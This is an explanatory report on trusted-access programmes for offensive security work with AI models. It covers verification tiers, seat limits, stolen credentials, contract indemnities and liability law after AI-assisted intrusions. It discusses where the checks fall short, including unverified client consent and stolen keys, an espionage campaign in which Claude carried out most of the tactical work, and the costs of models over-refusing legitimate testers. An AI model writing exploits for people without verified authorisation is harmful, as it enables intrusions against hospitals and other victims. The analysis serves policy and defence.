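| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing, imitating attackers, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
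| Intended members | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters | Testing firms and in-house attack teams | Teams that test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Maximum users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

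Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must show that it does this work professionally. One item of evidence from a recognised outside body is enough, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for discovering a vulnerability. An in-house team needs proof of its employer's security programme and of its own skills. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

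Every organisation must attest to certain security measures. Defense members must use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they must also use a login method that resists phishing, such as a hardware key, whose credentials a fake website cannot capture and reuse. Red Team members already need such logins, along with company accounts and devices, limits on outbound network connections, and background checks on staff. Specialized members also need single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

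Anthropic judges what members ask for as well as who they are. At every tier, it prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. These bans apply even with the owner's consent, so a tester hired to check whether a website can withstand a flood of traffic cannot use Claude to generate that traffic.

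The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic does not say on the help page which agency takes part or who decides if Anthropic and the agency disagree. Under the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Glasswing members who moved into this tier did not need reapproval for current models.

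### OpenAI's Daybreak and Google's Fairwind

OpenAI's pilot let individuals verify their identity through an automated check and offered more permissive models to a few organisations. In April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cyber defence effort. Since August it has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for penetration testing and exploit development.

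OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, including some for authentication bypasses. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. Blue access removed the filters around the model, but the model itself still refused nearly everything in the test. To change that, OpenAI had to train a different, specialised model for Red members, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%.

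Access also varies by model. In its September tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured a large gain from Blue safeguards, but it now gives Blue members only the standard safeguards on Astra and both GPT-6.2 models. Red members get fewer refusals on all three. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals for Blue members on Astra too.

Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business check by Persona, an identity verification company that Anthropic also uses, followed by OpenAI's review of whether the applicant is suitable. Members need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model. By default, they can reach it through the API only from approved network addresses.

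Google's equivalent is for organisations. Flynn (2026) announced it in September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, with more than 650 partners and priority for governments, critical infrastructure operators and major technology platforms. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company examines each applicant's security history and "record of ethical operations". Partners may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, and must track how employees use it.

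### A small firm tests a hospital

Suppose a hospital hires a four-person firm to test its network. The firm is three years old and has no accreditation or CVE credit. It wants Claude to help it write exploits, so it needs Red Team Access.

Anthropic has a separate route for small firms like this one. The firm must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services, and employ at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It must also supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

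Membership alone covers only work on the firm's own systems. To work for clients, the firm must also register its testing as a managed service, in which its staff operate the model and clients receive only finished results. In its application, the firm describes the service and names a company officer who signs off on the application. The review takes about a week. If the firm waits for Red Team approval before applying, the two reviews will take at least three weeks at Anthropic's target speeds.

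Once the firm has both approvals, Anthropic knows a good deal about it but little about the job at the hospital.

| Fact | Evidence in the application | What Anthropic still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The firm exists | Name, address and registration number | Little, if public records match |
| The applicant is who they claim to be | Photo ID and possibly a selfie | Little, unless the ID is forged |
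| The firm does real testing | Certifications, public information and one recent document | That its current work resembles its past work |
| Its accounts and devices are secure | The firm's attestation | Most of it, though Anthropic's developer console enforces some login settings |
| The hospital authorised this test | None from the hospital | All of it |
| Each target is within the agreed scope | No list of targets | All of it |

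The redacted document could come from a different client, and the managed-service approval covers a type of service regardless of which clients buy it. Anthropic asks in-house teams for confirmation of advance approval, but its published evidence list for testing firms does not include this. Its usage policy still requires the owner's consent, but the firm could submit the same application whether or not the hospital had consented. A programme member with a contract and one without can therefore still send the same request from equally well-verified accounts.

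An honest firm can also exceed its permission. The hospital can authorise an attack on servers it owns, but its patient portal may run on a software supplier's computers, and the supplier may not have agreed. A provider that saw the contract would still need to know who controls each address it lists.

The firm's position at OpenAI is less clear. OpenAI allows Daybreak members to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission. But it limits Daybreak to internal security work and excludes "externally offered security services", which seems to describe a penetration test for a paying client. OpenAI directs companies that offer external services to its partner programme, which may be a harder route for a firm of four. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that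 may use the models in their products and services.

The hospital could apply to these programmes itself, and Google gives healthcare providers priority. But Google does not let partners share their access, and Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply.

Providers could ask the system's owner to confirm that a test is authorized instead of relying on the tester's word. Anthropic already asks applicants who use a cloud service to run a command that proves they administer the account. A hospital could similarly prove that it controls a set of network addresses, then name the testing firm, the dates and the permitted methods. The provider could check whether the targets in the firm's commands are among those addresses. This would not work for every system, and an intruder who had already taken over an administrator's account could approve the attack.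 The provider would also learn which hospital was about to have its weaknesses tested, which the hospital might prefer to keep confidential.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest members

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one because its safeguards are looser. If the stolen API keys used in the political hacker's month-long campaign had expired every seven days, the hacker would have had to steal new ones several times. But a seven-day key would still leave enough time for an attack like the one in which suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took over a company's cloud systems in three hours. This is a good reason to abolish long-lived keys, as Anthropic plans to do for Defense Access. Red Team and Specialized members already have to turn off API keys in Anthropic's developer console.

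Phishing-resistant logins stop a thief who has only a password, but not one who controls a tester's computer after the tester has logged in. The rules on company devices and malware protection address that risk. The seat limits also help by leaving fewer accounts to take over. If an attacker had an independent 1% chance of taking over each account in a year, the chance of getting at least one would be about 53% at a firm with 75 accounts and 22% at a firm with 25.

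None of these measures stops a dishonest employee, who has a real identity, a genuine certificate and an approved computer. Background checks find only past misconduct that left a record. The intruder who claimed bug-bounty payments from extorted companies shows that a history of useful security work is not proof of honesty either. Verification may still deter insiders, because the provider can give their names to investigators.

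Providers therefore continue to monitor members. Anthropic requires data retention for the programme and, by default, lets people review automated safety flags. Members are harder to monitor than ordinary users because Red Team members routinely write exploits. A target unrelated to any of the member's clients would be a warning sign, but the provider would need a list of clients to notice it. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Anthropic's strongest models can use the programme for internal work without retention, which leaves investigators less to examine if something goes wrong.

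OpenAI says in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it compares activity with threat intelligence to find compromised accounts. When it finds abuse, it can require a new login, reduce a member's usage, move the member to a lower tier or remove access. OpenAI tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

### Applicants who cannot meet the rules

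Independent researchers can pass an identity check and still not qualify for the access their work requires. At Anthropic, an individual bug bounty hunter can get Defense Access, which covers checking whether a vulnerability is real. Individuals cannot get Red Team Access, which covers exploit development and penetration testing, regardless of skill. At OpenAI, individuals generally cannot get Red, and Blue does not loosen the safeguards on the newest models. A testing firm less than a year old cannot use Anthropic's small-firm route, even if its founders have decades of experience.

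The case for these limits is that an organisation can supervise its testers, control their devices and face consequences if one of them commits a crime, while an individual works unsupervised. But many people who find vulnerabilities work alone, and the limits exclude them without any evidence that they are dishonest.

Verification can also make a provider more suspicious of everyone outside the programme. In the example at the start of this section, 60% of legitimate testers pass the checks. If they all move to verified accounts, the other 40% remain among ordinary users, along with nearly all the intruders. The odds that an ordinary user's exploit request is malicious then rise from 1:100 to about 1:40, which gives the provider more reason to block the remaining testers even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

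Foreign applicants face a further obstacle. In October, Anthropic said it considered an organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone would divert the model's abilities, and the risk that access "could be compelled". A government may be able to order even an honest testing firm to hand over its account, and no certificate will remove that risk. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Its highest tier depends on a review involving the US government, though it says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, including some abroad. In April, OpenAI planned to extend access over time with "trusted democratic allies and partners". Local testers for a hospital outside those countries may not get the same tools, though the hospital needs protection just as much.

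### Companies as judges of who is a defender

Private companies' decisions now affect who can use the strongest models to defend computer systems. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can keep using the generally available models and reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the second application.

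OpenAI addressed this concern in April, writing that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed clear, objective criteria such as identity verification, which it would increasingly automate. But OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a judgement about usefulness that will tend to favour a large security company over a consultant with three clients. In its plan, OpenAI acknowledged that many small hospitals, schools and water utilities cannot operate such models themselves, and proposed to reach them through security companies and public programmes. This could protect more hospitals, but the intermediaries would choose the tools.

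Anthropic relies partly on outside bodies, since a testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or a CVE credit that one of them awarded. This makes Anthropic's decisions more predictable and easier to check, but it also lets those bodies partly decide who qualifies, and their requirements suit established firms. Anthropic defends its approach in general terms by saying it wants to spread advanced abilities "as widely as we responsibly can", and the programme has become more open during 2026. In April, Mythos was available to about 50 organisations, and now an individual maintainer of open-source software can apply.

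The companies have published more about the size and benefits of these programmes than about their mistakes. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic considers this an undercount because the survey covered a limited number of partners. The figure is good evidence that vetted defenders use the access productively, but it does not show how many suitable applicants Anthropic turned away or how many unsuitable ones it admitted.

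Evidence on how long approval takes is mixed. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked one morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon, under the simpler programme that preceded the three tiers. Anthropic now says its Red Team reviews are slow because of high demand. It gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it considers them for a higher one, so the hospital's testers could analyse malware while they waited for permission to write exploits.

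To judge whether the checks work, an outsider would need to know how often providers approve each type of applicant and how many verified accounts they later remove for abuse. The second figure would cover only the abuse that providers noticed.

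## How contracts divide responsibility

A provider that cannot check whether a system's owner agreed to a test can still use contracts to divide responsibility. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all prohibit customers from using their models to break into systems illegally. Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms also specify who pays for some of the damage if a customer does so anyway.

### What users and providers promise

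Anthropic's ban on unauthorised bypassing of security controls also covers users of other companies' products built on Claude. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) added a section on attacks against computers and networks in September 2025, citing new risks from AI agents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits content that facilitates illegal activity.

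Someone who uses a deployer's product may never have seen these policies. xAI, which develops the Grok models, states in its enterprise terms that it has no direct contract with its customers' end users. Providers instead require the deployer to make its customers follow the rules.

OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, tell customers that they look for violations. OpenAI writes that it monitors and enforces its policies. Under its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google logs paying customers' prompts and answers for a limited time to detect and prevent violations. Its help page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a combination of automated systems and human review. None of the three companies promises to catch a given share of attacks or to warn victims.

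OpenAI comes closest to a promise about detection, though only indirectly. Its May 2025 services agreement warrants that its services will match its documentation in all material respects. A newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, so some clauses may have changed. The documentation now includes OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which describes automated monitoring for suspicious activity. If OpenAI quietly switched that monitoring off, a customer could argue that it had broken the warranty. A single missed attack would give the customer a much weaker case, because OpenAI promises no level of accuracy and warns that it is still calibrating the system.

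### What deployers take on

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a deployer is responsible for all activity under its account, and the deployer's customers may use Claude only as the usage policy allows. The deployer must answer Anthropic's reasonable requests for information, including those to verify its identity and how it uses the model. If Anthropic reasonably believes that even one end user is breaking the policy, it may suspend the deployer's access to some or all services without owing the deployer anything for the interruption.

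OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also makes deployers responsible for what their end users do. OpenAI may ask a deployer to suspend an end user's account, and may suspend it itself if the deployer is slow to act.

The providers extend this responsibility to agents. Google makes developers "solely responsible" for the actions an agent performs. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require anyone who uses its agentic features to set appropriate limits and review what the agent does. So if a deployer's coding agent breaks into the wrong server, the deployer cannot excuse itself by saying that the model chose the target.

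These duties depend more on results than on effort. A deployer that checks every customer's passport is as responsible for an attack by a customer as one that accepts anonymous sign-ups, even though its customers are less likely to carry one out.

Anthropic's terms also contain an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses from a claim. If an outsider sues Anthropic because an end user broke the usage policy, the deployer must defend the case and pay any judgment. The terms normally cap liability at the fees the deployer paid in the previous 12 months, but the cap does not apply to indemnities. Anthropic indemnifies deployers in return, but only for intellectual property claims, such as an allegation that Claude's output copies someone's work. OpenAI's indemnity for API customers also concerns intellectual property, so a deployer sued over a break-in can't use either one.

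### Stricter terms for trusted access

Customers with trusted access have looser safeguards but must accept stricter contract terms. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* requires each customer to warrant that its application for access is accurate and to report material changes. Only the customer's own staff may use the access, and the customer may not share or sell the model's abilities to others without OpenAI's written consent. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials, including its API keys and user IDs.

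The member must also indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims that arise when anyone uses those credentials in breach of the addendum, except for government bodies that cannot lawfully agree to this. The main agreement's limits on the customer's liability do not apply to the addendum.

Lifting the limits may change little for lawsuits by victims, because OpenAI's May 2025 agreement already left indemnities uncapped. It matters more for OpenAI's own losses. If a member that pays $50,000 a year carelessly lets an outsider use its access, and OpenAI spends $400,000 dealing with the consequences, OpenAI could recover at most $50,000 under the May 2025 agreement, unless the carelessness amounted to gross negligence. Under the addendum, it could try to recover the full $400,000. The addendum does not lift the limits on OpenAI's liability to the member.

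The indemnity may also cover the use of stolen credentials, because it applies to "any use" of the credentials that violates the addendum and does not specify who the user is. If a criminal stole a security firm's key and attacked a bank with it, the firm might have to pay for OpenAI's share of the damage. An arbitrator could read the clause more narrowly, but a member would be unwise to count on that.

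Members of Anthropic's verification programme need separate approval for each service or product they offer to clients, and Anthropic can remove a member that offers one without approval. It accepts applications for managed services, like that of the hospital's testing firm, and for what it calls constrained products, which are tools for defensive work whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. The member must leave data retention on.

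Under the October 2026 rules, Anthropic was not yet accepting products that let customers prompt the model freely. Anthropic gives no reason on its help page, but its conditions for the other offerings suggest the reason is that it has checked the member but knows little about the member's customers. In a managed service, only the firm's own staff write prompts. If the firm instead let 500 customers write their own, the model would treat all of them like the firm's vetted testers, and a single intruder among them could ask for an exploit.

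Customers of some platforms built on Claude can also apply to Anthropic in their own name through a link from the platform, so that Anthropic checks the people who will write the prompts.

### How a provider tells end users apart

Most deployers don't need trusted access, and many of their products let customers prompt the model. The provider then receives requests from thousands of people through one account. A running risk score for that account is of little use, because one intruder's ten suspicious requests are mixed with everyone else's.

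OpenAI offers deployers a safety identifier, a string that stays the same for each end user and that the deployer attaches to each of that user's requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends creating it by hashing the username or email address. Hashing turns either one into a string that is hard to reverse, so OpenAI can group one person's requests without learning who the person is. If OpenAI flags a request, the deployer can look up the sender.

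The identifier also affects who loses access. When suspicious cyber activity passes a threshold on the models these checks cover, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the deployer's whole organisation if the deployer sends no identifiers. A coding tool with 5,000 customers could then be unable to serve any of them because of one customer's activity. If the deployer does send identifiers, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

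Identifiers are optional and depend on the deployer's sign-up process, so an intruder who opens a second account gets a second identifier. In its developer guide *Safety checks*, OpenAI asks deployers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. It also advises them to require a login, and notes that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further.

Some deployers reach the model through an intermediary, such as OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies. This can hide end users from the provider. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that the service uses the identifier a deployer supplies to create a hashed identity, which it then passes on. If the deployer supplies no identifier, all its end users share one identity, and a block that one of them triggers can affect the whole account. Marking a user as inactive in OpenRouter's records does not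 stop that user's requests, so the deployer has to block them itself. Intermediaries now need OpenAI's approval before they give others direct access to its models.

Cloud platforms can also limit what the provider sees. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service that offers models from several companies, does not yet support the human review of safety flags that Anthropic's verification programme normally requires. For now, Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations with an exemption from data retention. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, programme members must switch on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. The contract can also differ, since OpenAI has a separate services agreement for Bedrock customers. A deployer therefore needs to find out who, if anyone, reviews suspicious requests on the platform it uses.

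### One attack traced through the contracts

Suppose Claude powers the coding assistant in the earlier example, where an intruder got past a medical clinic's login check and copied patient records. The deployer has ordinary access and paid Anthropic $40,000 in the past year. The clinic loses $2 million.

| Party | What it could have seen | What it had promised |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | The whole attack | To follow the deployer's terms |
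| Deployer | The false company name on the account, the payment details and the sessions in its tool | To Anthropic, that its customers would follow the usage policy |
| Anthropic | The commands and results that passed through Claude | To the deployer, a service "as is"; to the clinic, nothing |
| Clinic | A login at an odd hour and the copying of files | Nothing to the other three |

If Anthropic notices the attack first, the clinic has no contractual right to a warning. Anthropic's terms treat the deployer's inputs and outputs as confidential. They allow disclosures that the law requires but have no specific exception for warning victims. Anthropic did notify affected organisations in the 2025 espionage case. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allows, but does not require, OpenAI to share information about abusive content to protect third parties once it has suspended or terminated a customer's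 access.

Now suppose the clinic sues Anthropic and a court awards it $600,000. Because the intruder broke the usage policy, the indemnity requires the deployer to pay the whole sum, 15 times its annual fees. The deployer also controls the defence, including the choice of lawyers, so a small software company could have to defend Anthropic's safeguards in court. If the deployer can pay only $250,000, Anthropic must pay the other $350,000, because the clinic can collect its judgment from Anthropic regardless of what the deployer owes.

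The deployer has one promising objection, which is that the indemnity does not apply to the extent that the allegation arises from Anthropic's own "violations of law" or breach of the agreement. If a statute required Anthropic to monitor for such attacks and it failed to, the deployer could refuse to pay for that failure. It is less clear whether ordinary carelessness counts as a violation of law. This matters because a victim who sues a provider will usually allege that the provider itself was careless. An arbitrator would decide the question, and the decision might never become public.

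If the clinic sues the deployer and wins the same $600,000, the deployer cannot pass the cost to Anthropic, whose indemnity covers only intellectual property. The deployer could argue that Anthropic broke the contract, but Anthropic never promised to catch intruders, and its liability would be capped at $40,000. The deployer can pursue the intruder under its own terms if it can identify them.

The deployer could be worse off with an OpenAI model. Under the May 2025 agreement, the deployer must indemnify OpenAI against any third-party claim related to the deployer's application, even if nobody broke the rules, and the clause has no exception for OpenAI's own fault.

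These terms don't bind the clinic, because a contract binds only those who agree to it. Anthropic cannot hold the clinic to the $40,000 limit or make it go to arbitration. The indemnity determines which company ultimately pays, but the clinic can still sue either one. The clinic also can't enforce the deployer's promise to Anthropic about its customers' behaviour, and OpenAI's agreement expressly gives outsiders no rights under it. The clinic therefore has to base its claim on liability law.

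A clinic that uses Claude for its own paperwork may have accepted Anthropic's commercial terms, and Anthropic could then argue that the limit and the arbitration clause apply after all. That argument looks weak, because the attack came through another customer's account and was unrelated to the clinic's own use of Claude.

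## Who is liable after an attack

The clinic has a strong claim against the intruder who copied its patient records, but the intruder may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The companies that could pay are much harder to sue successfully.

### The intruder

The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or exceeds the access they have, and obtains information from it. A separate offence covers sending code or commands that intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. Guilt therefore depends on the owner's consent, not on the tool used. If a hired tester and an intruder run the same model-written script against the same login page, only the intruder commits a crime.

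The US Supreme Court clarified what it means to exceed authorised access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not broken this part of the Act, because he was entitled to enter the database, whatever his reason. It compared the test to a gate that is either up or down. The intruder was not entitled to enter the clinic's system and so fails this test. A tester who has permission to attack the clinic's website but goes on to open its payroll server also fails it, but may have a defence if the contract was unclear and the mistake was honest. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research.

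Victims can also sue "the violator", here the intruder, under the Act, usually by showing that they lost at least $5,000 within a year. The same clause rules out claims for the negligent design of software or hardware, so the clinic could not use it to sue Anthropic for building a poor classifier.

### Makers and suppliers of hacking tools

Many countries also punish people who make or supply tools for computer crime, even if they never break into a system. Article 6 of the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires this. Britain's main provision is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, and Germany's is section 202c of its Criminal Code.

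| Law | Which tools count | What the maker or supplier must intend or believe | Is likely misuse enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Those designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Intends the tool to serve such a crime | No |
| UK, section 3A | Any article, including a program or data | Intends criminal use, or supplies the article believing that criminal use is likely | Yes, for suppliers who believe it |
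| Germany, section 202c | Programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes | Is preparing such a crime | No |

The convention's article covers tools made "primarily" for crime and exempts tools meant for authorised testing. The drafters decided against covering only tools made exclusively for crime, because prosecutors could rarely prove a case. They also decided against covering every tool that criminals could use, because that would include ordinary security software. A general-purpose model, used mostly for ordinary code and text, falls well outside this definition. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to help with advanced attacks, comes closer, but OpenAI supplies it for authorised work. Someone who retrained an open-weight model for break-ins and advertised it to criminals would probably fall under the article.

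German security professionals feared that section 202c, which took effect in 2007, would make their everyday tools illegal. A security company's director and a university lecturer were among those who complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court declined to take up the complaints because, on its reading of the law, the complainants faced no real risk of prosecution. It held that the section covers a program only if someone developed or altered it intending to commit the computer crimes it targets, and that intention shows outwardly, so being useful for crime is not enough. The court added that people who obtain real malware to test a consenting client's systems are not preparing a crime.

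This reading also protects general-purpose models, but not necessarily everything they produce. Ransomware that a model writes on request is a program with a criminal purpose, and a user who orders it for an attack has made or obtained it. Whether the provider has also "made" it is an open question. If it has, a prosecutor would still have to show that the provider was preparing a crime, which is implausible for a company that tries to block such requests.

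Of the three offences, section 3A poses the greatest legal risk to a provider, because a supplier can be guilty without wanting any crime to happen. Suppose a model has ten million users and one in 10,000 is malicious. The provider can expect about 1,000 malicious users and be practically certain that somebody will use the model for a crime. If that certainty were enough for guilt, supplying a popular programming language would also be an offence. The official guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales weighs against this result. Under it, prosecutors should consider whether someone developed the article for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and how widely people use it for lawful purposes.

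A prosecutor could instead treat a single script as the article and ask what the provider believed about the user who received it. If the detector's precision is only 1%, as in the earlier example, a flag would not support a belief that crime was likely. Prosecutors would also normally need to identify a responsible person at the company who held that belief, and a classifier's score is not a person's belief. The provider would face a real risk of liability if investigators had concluded that an account belonged to an extortionist and the company kept supplying exploits to it.

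### Negligence claims against a provider

A provider that commits no crime can still owe compensation. In most common-law systems, including those of the US states and England, the clinic would have to prove that the provider owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused a loss the law recognises.

**Duty.** People generally have no duty to protect strangers from other people's crimes, but there are exceptions, including one for those whose own conduct created or increased the danger. The clinic would argue that this exception applies to the provider because its model wrote the exploit. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* reports that the UKJT, a British legal taskforce, concluded that existing English law, including negligence, can generally deal with harm from AI. That conclusion makes a new statute less necessary, but it does not establish that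 a provider owes a duty to a stranger who is hacked.

The kind of loss is another obstacle, because courts are much more willing to recognise a duty to avoid injury or damage to property than a duty to avoid purely financial loss. In 2019, the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a gas leak could not recover the income they lost when residents moved away, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. Much of the clinic's $2 million loss is staff time, cancelled appointments and consultants' fees, and courts disagree about whether corrupted data count as damaged property. A patient injured because the clinic's systems were down would have a better chance of establishing a duty than the clinic would.

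**Breach.** The provider breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this in 1947. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose that extra human review would cost a provider $300,000 a year and prevent one $2 million break-in every five years. P × L is 0.2 × $2 million, or $400,000 a year, so the provider should have paid for the review. But if the review also delayed legitimate testers and cost them $150,000 a year, B would be $450,000 a year and omitting the review would be reasonable.

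This is close to the rule for deciding when to block a request. The main difference is that a judge or jury applies it after the attack, knowing that it succeeded and having heard from the victim. Blocked testers, who bear part of B, are usually not in court. Most juries also receive a looser instruction to decide what a reasonable company would have done.

**Causation.** The clinic has to show that proper care would, more likely than not, have prevented its loss. Suppose the provider carelessly switched off a monitor that had an 80% chance of catching the attack. If a blocked intruder would still have had an even chance of succeeding with another model, the monitor would have had only a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of preventing the loss. The claim then fails, even though the monitor would probably have caught the attack. Uplift therefore matters in court as well as in a provider's blocking policy.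 A provider can argue that free tools would have served the intruder just as well, and the clinic may need an expert to show that they would not.

A careless party can sometimes avoid liability when someone else's deliberate crime caused the harm. American courts usually reject this defence if the danger of that crime is what made the conduct careless. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station had offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road, killing that driver, and the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. The teenagers were reckless but did not intend to kill anyone, so the case is not a perfect match. Still, a provider that runs classifiers to stop intruders can hardly argue that it did not foresee them. Legal experts expect foreseeability to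 be a main test in AI negligence cases, according to *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a New York Times report.

Business leaders disagree about who should be responsible. InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026), a Ukrainian article about a debate at the Reuters NEXT conference, reports that Kraft Heinz's chief executive wanted model developers to bear more responsibility. A Google representative compared developers to computer makers, whom nobody blames for crimes committed on their machines. The comparison is weak for a hosted model because the provider, unlike a computer maker, processes its customers' commands and can refuse them. It works better for an open-weight model running on the intruder's own computer.

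The head of UPS pointed out in the same debate that companies must protect the data they collect. Many courts would reduce the award to a company that failed to do so. If a jury valued the clinic's recoverable losses at $1 million and found it 40% at fault for ignoring a login at an odd hour, the clinic would receive $600,000.

The clinic could bring the same kind of claim against the deployer. The deployer had accepted a false company name, which may make its carelessness easier to prove. But it did not train the model and may have had no way to improve the model's refusals.

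### Liability for helping a wrongdoer

The clinic could also argue that the provider helped the intruder. Lawyers call this secondary liability, and two recent US Supreme Court decisions have made it harder to establish.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim against Facebook, Twitter and Google over an attack in which a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub for the Islamic State group (ISIS). One victim's family had sued under an antiterrorism law that applies to anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS supporters used their platforms and did too little to remove them. The Court held that liability requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and that a weaker showing of knowledge calls for a stronger showing of assistance, and vice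 versa. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment, and nobody alleged that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack.

A model provider's assistance can be much closer to the crime. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Claude did most of the tactical work against the actual targets, by Anthropic's estimate, which satisfies the assistance part of the test far better than hosting a video does. A provider usually lacks the required knowledge while the intruder's false pretext holds, but it could gain that knowledge once investigators understand what is happening. If it then let the intruder continue for weeks to gather evidence, it would risk meeting both parts of the test.

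The U.S. Supreme Court also found that the family had identified no duty requiring a company to cut off customers after discovering that they used its service for illegal purposes. Providers will cite this finding, but the case interpreted one federal law, and state courts may set their own rules. The law firm Akerman notes that Justice Jackson joined the opinion on the understanding that it was narrow in important respects.

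In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, over its subscribers' music piracy. Over about two years, a monitoring firm sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement. Cox warned and suspended subscribers, but terminated only 32 for infringement while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in March 2026, holding that a service provider is liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe, and that knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. Plaintiffs can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that its service had no substantial lawful use.

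A general-purpose model would easily pass this test because it has many lawful uses and its provider forbids break-ins. But *Cox* is a copyright case, and a negligence claim does not require intent. Seven justices joined the majority opinion. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but wrote that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability" (Axios, *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case*, 2026). The majority seems to have abandoned a standard that appeal courts had used for over 50 years, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability (Ochoa, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, 2026). The legal scholar Ronald Mann expects lawyers to cite the ruling in disputes about AI that goes wrong in ways nobody designed it to (*Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*).

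Cox supplied an internet connection, but it could not tell one person in a household from another and had no direct control over what they did. In contrast, a model provider's own system writes the exploit, and its classifiers can stop the answer partway through. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, relates this difference to the older distinction between carriers such as phone companies, which are not liable for what callers say, and publishers, which choose their words. In June 2026, a German court ruled that Google is liable for its AI search summaries because they are an expression of Google's own business activities. The ruling concerned the summaries' content, so it doesn't settle who is liable for a break-in, but it undermines the argument that a model only passes on other people's words.

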